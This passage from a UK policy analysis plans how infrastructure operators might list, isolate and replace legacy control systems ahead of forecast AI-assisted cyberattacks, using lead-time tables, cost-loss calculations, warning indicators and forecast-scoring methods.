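Two of the lead times have precedents. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which covers insecure consumer devices, became law in December 2022, and its security duties applied from April 2024, almost 17 months later. For replacement, the government announced in July 2020 that mobile operators had until the end of 2027, nearly seven and a half years, to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. The table allows only three years for replacement, on the optimistic assumption that one operator's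 control systems are easier to replace than equipment across a national network. The lead times for listing, isolation and rehearsal are planning assumptions, and each operator should substitute its own.

| Measure | Lead time | Latest start for the end of 2027 | Latest start for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse running the service without its legacy systems | 4 months | End of August 2027 | End of August 2028 |
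| Isolate the riskiest systems, if a list already exists | 9 months | End of March 2027 | End of March 2028 |
| List legacy systems, then isolate the riskiest | 6 + 9 months | End of September 2026: **too late** | End of September 2027 |
| Bring new legal duties into force after the Bill becomes law | 17 months | End of July 2026: **too late** | End of July 2027 |
| List legacy systems, then replace them | 6 + 36 months | End of June 2024: **too late** | End of June 2025: **too late** |

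Even on the later reading, operators needed to start replacement a year before Horne's lecture to finish in time. An operator that starts listing its systems in December 2026 would finish replacing them at the end of May 2030. Isolation, once in place, therefore has to protect the old systems for more than two years.

An operator starting from nothing in December 2026 would finish isolation at the end of February 2028, two months after the earlier date. It could make up the time by isolating systems as it finds them. If isolation begins two months into the search instead of six, it finishes at the end of October 2027.

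### Finding and isolating the systems

An operator cannot respond to a warning about a software flaw unless it knows where it runs the affected software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to UK organisations about a group of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An engineer who receives one still has to find out which machines contain PHP, which may be part of a product that another company installed years ago.

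The government rated 28% of public-sector IT as risky legacy technology in 2024. This is only a rough guide to how much there is to find, because it does not cover privately owned power stations and water companies, whose share may be larger or smaller. At the same proportion, an operator with 500 systems would have 140 legacy systems. A team that isolated four a month would need 35 months to isolate them all, and would finish only 36 in the plan's nine months. The list therefore has to include what each system does and what connects to it, so that the team can choose which 36 to isolate.

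Qualified staff may be harder to find than money. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that very few people have deep expertise in both office computing and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An office security specialist who disconnects a control computer without understanding the plant could shut down the service the plan is meant to protect.

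Isolation also does not stop every attack. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents in large organisations began through a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote service. Cutting a legacy system off from the internet helps most against flaws in public-facing applications and remote services. It helps less against someone who has stolen an engineer's password, and it does nothing about an intruder who is already inside, so the team has to look for existing footholds before it closes the connections.

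Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes new NCSC guidance on moving data between networks with different security needs. The guidance contains six design principles, and practical advice and templates are due to follow. Operators should use the principles for new gateways, but they can remove unused connections without waiting for the templates.

### Why replacement starts late

Horne described organisations keeping old systems running "for just one more year" and postponing upgrades to save money. A 42-month programme has to start long before the threat is visible, so a one-year delay is more harmful than it looks when the forecast date is two years away. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, cites a 2025 review of digital government that found funding decisions typically favoured programmes with short-term, predictable returns, often at the expense of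 resilience and security.

AI may speed up parts of the work, such as explaining old code to engineers who did not write it. However, experts told POST that AI cannot modernise legacy software by itself and that mistakes could have severe consequences. A planner should therefore not shorten the three-year lead time because they expect better AI to do the job, even if that improvement in AI is the reason for the plan.

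### The new legal duties

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the UK's 2018 rules on the security of essential services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) says the government introduced it on 12 November 2025. It would regulate larger data centres and many companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that by late September 2026 it had reached Report stage, one of its last stages in the House of Lords. techUK still called it a Bill in November.

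Passing the bill will not bring all its duties into force, because the detailed duties of critical suppliers depend on later regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with regulations and a consultation to follow.

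Suppose the Bill becomes law at the end of January 2027 and its duties apply 17 months later, at the end of June 2028. An operator that waits until then to start its list would finish isolation at the end of September 2029, nine months after the later threat date. If the regulations were delayed by 16 months, as the EU's AI duties were, the operator would finish in January 2031.

The Bill can make slower operators catch up and give regulators better information, but ministers cannot rely on it for the first round of isolation. They need operators to start that voluntarily or under existing duties. The NCSC has already asked infrastructure operators to plan their responses to severe cyber threats, according to Osborne Clarke. Regulators could ask for those plans now, and for a list of the legacy systems each plan depends on.

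### When "likely" is enough to spend money

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies paying for protection. Applied here, the cost-loss rule is to act when

p × e × L > C

A planner should buy the measure if they think p, the probability of the harmful event, is higher than the break-even probability, C / (e × L). C is the measure's cost, e is the share of the loss it would prevent, and L is the loss if the event happens without it.

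The sums below are invented. Two isolation programmes, in different sectors, would each prevent 40% of a £200 million loss, but programme B costs more because its legacy systems are spread over more sites.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £40m | £48m |
| Loss prevented if the attacks happen | £80m | £80m |
| Break-even probability | 50% | 60% |
| Average net benefit at 55% | £4m | −£4m |
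| Average net benefit at 65% | £12m | £4m |
| Average net benefit at 75% | £20m | £12m |

"Likely" means 55–75%, so programme A passes at every probability in the band. Programme B loses money on average at 55% and saves money at 75%, so "likely" is too imprecise to decide on B, and the planner has to ask NCSC for a number. The analysts would only need to say whether they think the probability is above or below 60%. If Horne's "highly likely" was the correct band for attacks at scale, both programmes would pass, so for programme B it is worth phoning to check which of the two accounts of his speech is right.

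The national probability also differs from any one operator's. Suppose 400 operators split the cost of programme A equally, at £100,000 each, and the attackers would hit ten of them. Each operator's chance of being hit is 0.65 × 10/400, or about 1.6%. If an attack costs the operator £5 million and its customers another £15 million, isolation saves an average of £130,000 per operator, but only £32,500 of this goes to the operator. The programme is worth its cost to the country, but no company would pay £100,000 to save £32,500. This is a strong reason for a legal duty or a subsidy, despite the delays both involve.

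Horne might object to the whole calculation. He argued in his lecture that the language of risk encourages boards to look for a level of danger they can tolerate and then stop, whereas security is a continuing contest. When asked when an organisation would be done investing, he said "never". He is right that attackers adapt. If half the operators in a sector isolate their systems, attackers may turn to the other half, which changes both p and e. But a board with a fixed budget still has to choose between isolating a control system and hiring two more analysts, and the rule at least requires it to state what it believes about each. The board can account for adaptation by repeating the calculation regularly.

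### If the threat arrives before the defence

The cost-loss rule so far assumes that the measure is ready when the event happens. To allow for timing, suppose the chance of reaching the settling rule's threshold is 0.4% a month in December 2026, and that this monthly chance then doubles every 8 months or every 4.7 months. These are AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber task horizons, and real attacks may not follow them. The 0.4% is chosen so that the faster rate gives a 65% chance, the midpoint of "likely", by the end of 2028.

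At the slower growth rate, the same starting figure gives only a 30% chance by the end of 2028, which is "unlikely". Reading the date as the end of 2027 makes an even bigger difference. Even at the faster rate, the chance by then is about 15%, or "highly unlikely". For NCSC's "likely" to apply to the earlier date, the starting figure would have to be almost seven times as high. A planner who asks NCSC for a number should therefore ask for one at each date.

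The next table shows the chance that the attacks reach that threshold before each measure takes effect.

| Measure | Ready after | Threat first, 8-month doubling | Threat first, 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse running without legacy systems | 4 months | 2% | 2% |
| List and isolate, starting December 2026 | 15 months | 12% | 20% |
| List and isolate, starting June 2027 | 21 months | 21% | 44% |
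| New legal duties, if the Bill becomes law in January 2027 | 19 months | 18% | 34% |
| List and replace, starting December 2026 | 42 months | 82% | Over 99% |

Waiting six months to start isolation raises the chance of being late by 9 percentage points at the slower growth rate and by 24 points at the faster one. The rate makes almost no difference to rehearsals, which an operator can finish within four months.

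To include timing in the cost-loss rule, the planner replaces p with the chance that the event happens after the measure is ready. For programme A at the faster rate, the chance up to the end of 2028 is 65% minus 20%, or 45%. The average loss prevented is then £36 million, slightly less than the £40 million cost. The programme therefore fails the rule, although it seemed to pass comfortably when the event was judged "likely".

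But isolation also stops some ordinary attacks and keeps working after 2028. If those benefits are worth £10 million, the total benefit is £46 million and the programme is worth starting now. If it starts in June 2027 instead, the total falls to £27 million, assuming the other benefits stay the same, and the programme is no longer worth its cost. This calculation understates the value of late measures because it treats the attacks as a single event, which isolation can prevent only if it is already in place. Attackers who have hit ten operators will probably try more, and a late programme would protect some of those later targets.

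At the slower growth rate, programme A prevents only about £15 million of AI-related losses even if it starts now, and the extra £10 million would not be enough to justify it. A finance ministry could reasonably reject it on that basis, but should say openly that it disagrees with NCSC's "likely", since the slower rate implies a 30% chance by the end of 2028.

### Three warning indicators

The planner cannot know in December 2026 which growth rate is right, so the plan should list the observations that would change it. The indicators below, with proposed numbers, cover what attackers do, what tools they can get, and whether the defensive work is on schedule.

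| Warning indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted intrusions through unsupported technology | NCSC confirms two at UK infrastructure operators within three months | Operators disconnect internet-facing legacy systems within 30 days, unless that would endanger the public |
| Capability of downloadable models | One takes over AISI's hardened test network without human help | NCSC publishes new probabilities within a month, and planners recalculate every break-even decision |
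| Progress on isolation | Operators have isolated fewer than 40% of their riskiest systems by the end of September 2027 | Regulators send specialist teams and require rehearsals at the operators furthest behind |

Two intrusions are far fewer than the ten in the settling rule, but by the time NCSC confirms ten, the forecast has come true and the warning is useless. Two cases could be a coincidence, so the action should be worth taking even if the alarm is false. Disconnecting exposed systems for a few weeks is inconvenient but reversible.

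The second indicator uses a downloadable model because its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. Success on AISI's network, which has no security team, would be good evidence that many more groups could attack a neglected power company, but it would not prove that attackers could break into a well-run one. If AISI changes the network, it should run an older model on both versions so that it can keep the trigger equally difficult to reach.

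The 40% threshold allows for a small delay. If the plan starts in December 2026 and operators list all their systems before isolating any, isolation runs from June 2027 to February 2028. Operators that isolate systems at a steady pace would be 44% of the way through by the end of September 2027.

Total incident counts would be easier to collect, but they are a poor indicator because they don't show how many attackers used AI or exploited legacy technology. Sources also disagree on the rate. RUSI reports more than 200 infrastructure incidents in the year to May 2026, about 17 a month, while Computer Weekly reports 200 in the first five months of 2026, or 40 a month. A trigger set at 30 a month would already have fired on Computer Weekly's figure but not on RUSI's. RUSI's figure is probably right, because RUSI hosted the lecture and Infosecurity Magazine gives the same dates.

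Officials should review all three indicators every three months, and immediately if one reaches its trigger. If AI's task horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 56% between quarterly reviews. Monthly reviews would catch changes sooner, but two or three incidents a month would be too few to tell a trend from chance.

Operators have to start listing their legacy systems before any warning, because every later action depends on that list. If attackers trigger the first indicator in mid-2027, an operator without a list will not know which systems to disconnect within 30 days, and quarterly reviews cannot make up for the late start.

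### Forecasts that a good plan makes untrue

If operators isolate their systems in time, attackers may never break into ten of them, and NCSC's "likely" will look like a false alarm. Scored at 65%, the midpoint of the range for "likely", the forecast would receive a Brier penalty of 0.4225, while a careless forecaster who said 20% would receive 0.04. Ministers might then trust the next warning less, even though acting on this one had helped prevent the break-ins.

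NCSC could reduce the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, for example a 70% chance if few operators isolate their systems and 35% if most do. Scorers would then use only the forecast whose condition came true. Horne's reported sentence does not mention what defenders do, so readers cannot tell whether NCSC's analysts had already allowed for better protection. Two figures would also help the planner, because the difference between them shows how much the analysts expect isolation to lower the probability.

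The 70% forecast would remain untested if most operators isolated their systems. Operators that have not yet done so can provide some evidence, as can decoys, which are computers that researchers put online to imitate old control systems and record attacks. A national programme does not protect the decoys, so attacks on them give some idea of what attackers would have done without it.

| Unprotected operators and decoys | Isolated operators | Entry in the record |
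|---|---|---|
| Many AI-assisted intrusions | Few | The threat arrived and isolation probably worked |
| Many AI-assisted intrusions | Many | The threat arrived and isolation failed |
| Few | Few | The forecast was probably too high |

The last row prevents "we stopped it" from excusing every miss. An agency should get credit for preventing an attack only if attackers were succeeding where the measure did not reach.

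Suppose 60 of 100 operators have isolated their systems and 40 have not. Attackers get into 2 of the 60 and 5 of the 40. The total of seven is below the threshold of ten, so the judgement is false as written. But if none of the 100 had isolated their systems and attackers had succeeded at the same rate as against the 40, there would have been 12 or 13 intrusions, and the judgement would have been true. Isolation would appear to have cut an operator's risk by about 73%.

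Five intrusions are too few to be sure of this. The 95% confidence interval for the intrusion rate among unprotected operators runs from 4% to 27%. The operators that isolate first may also already have better security, which would make isolation look more effective than it is. Attackers may also move from protected operators to unprotected ones, which would inflate the estimate of how many intrusions would have happened without the programme.

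If regulators don't have enough specialists to help every operator at once, they could secure the most dangerous systems first and then choose the order of the remaining operators by lot. This would make the comparison fairer, because the operators helped early and those still waiting would differ only by chance. Attackers could still move from one group to the other, though.

For each forecast, the record should contain the original probability, the assumed level of protection, the date each operator finished isolation, and the attacks on operators and decoys. It should keep the plain Brier score as well as the adjusted verdict, so readers can see how much the adjustment matters. An auditor with no stake in the programme should set the rules before isolation begins. Afterwards, NCSC will want credit for a correct warning and operators will want proof that their money was well spent, so both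 will have reason to conclude that the attacks would have happened without isolation.
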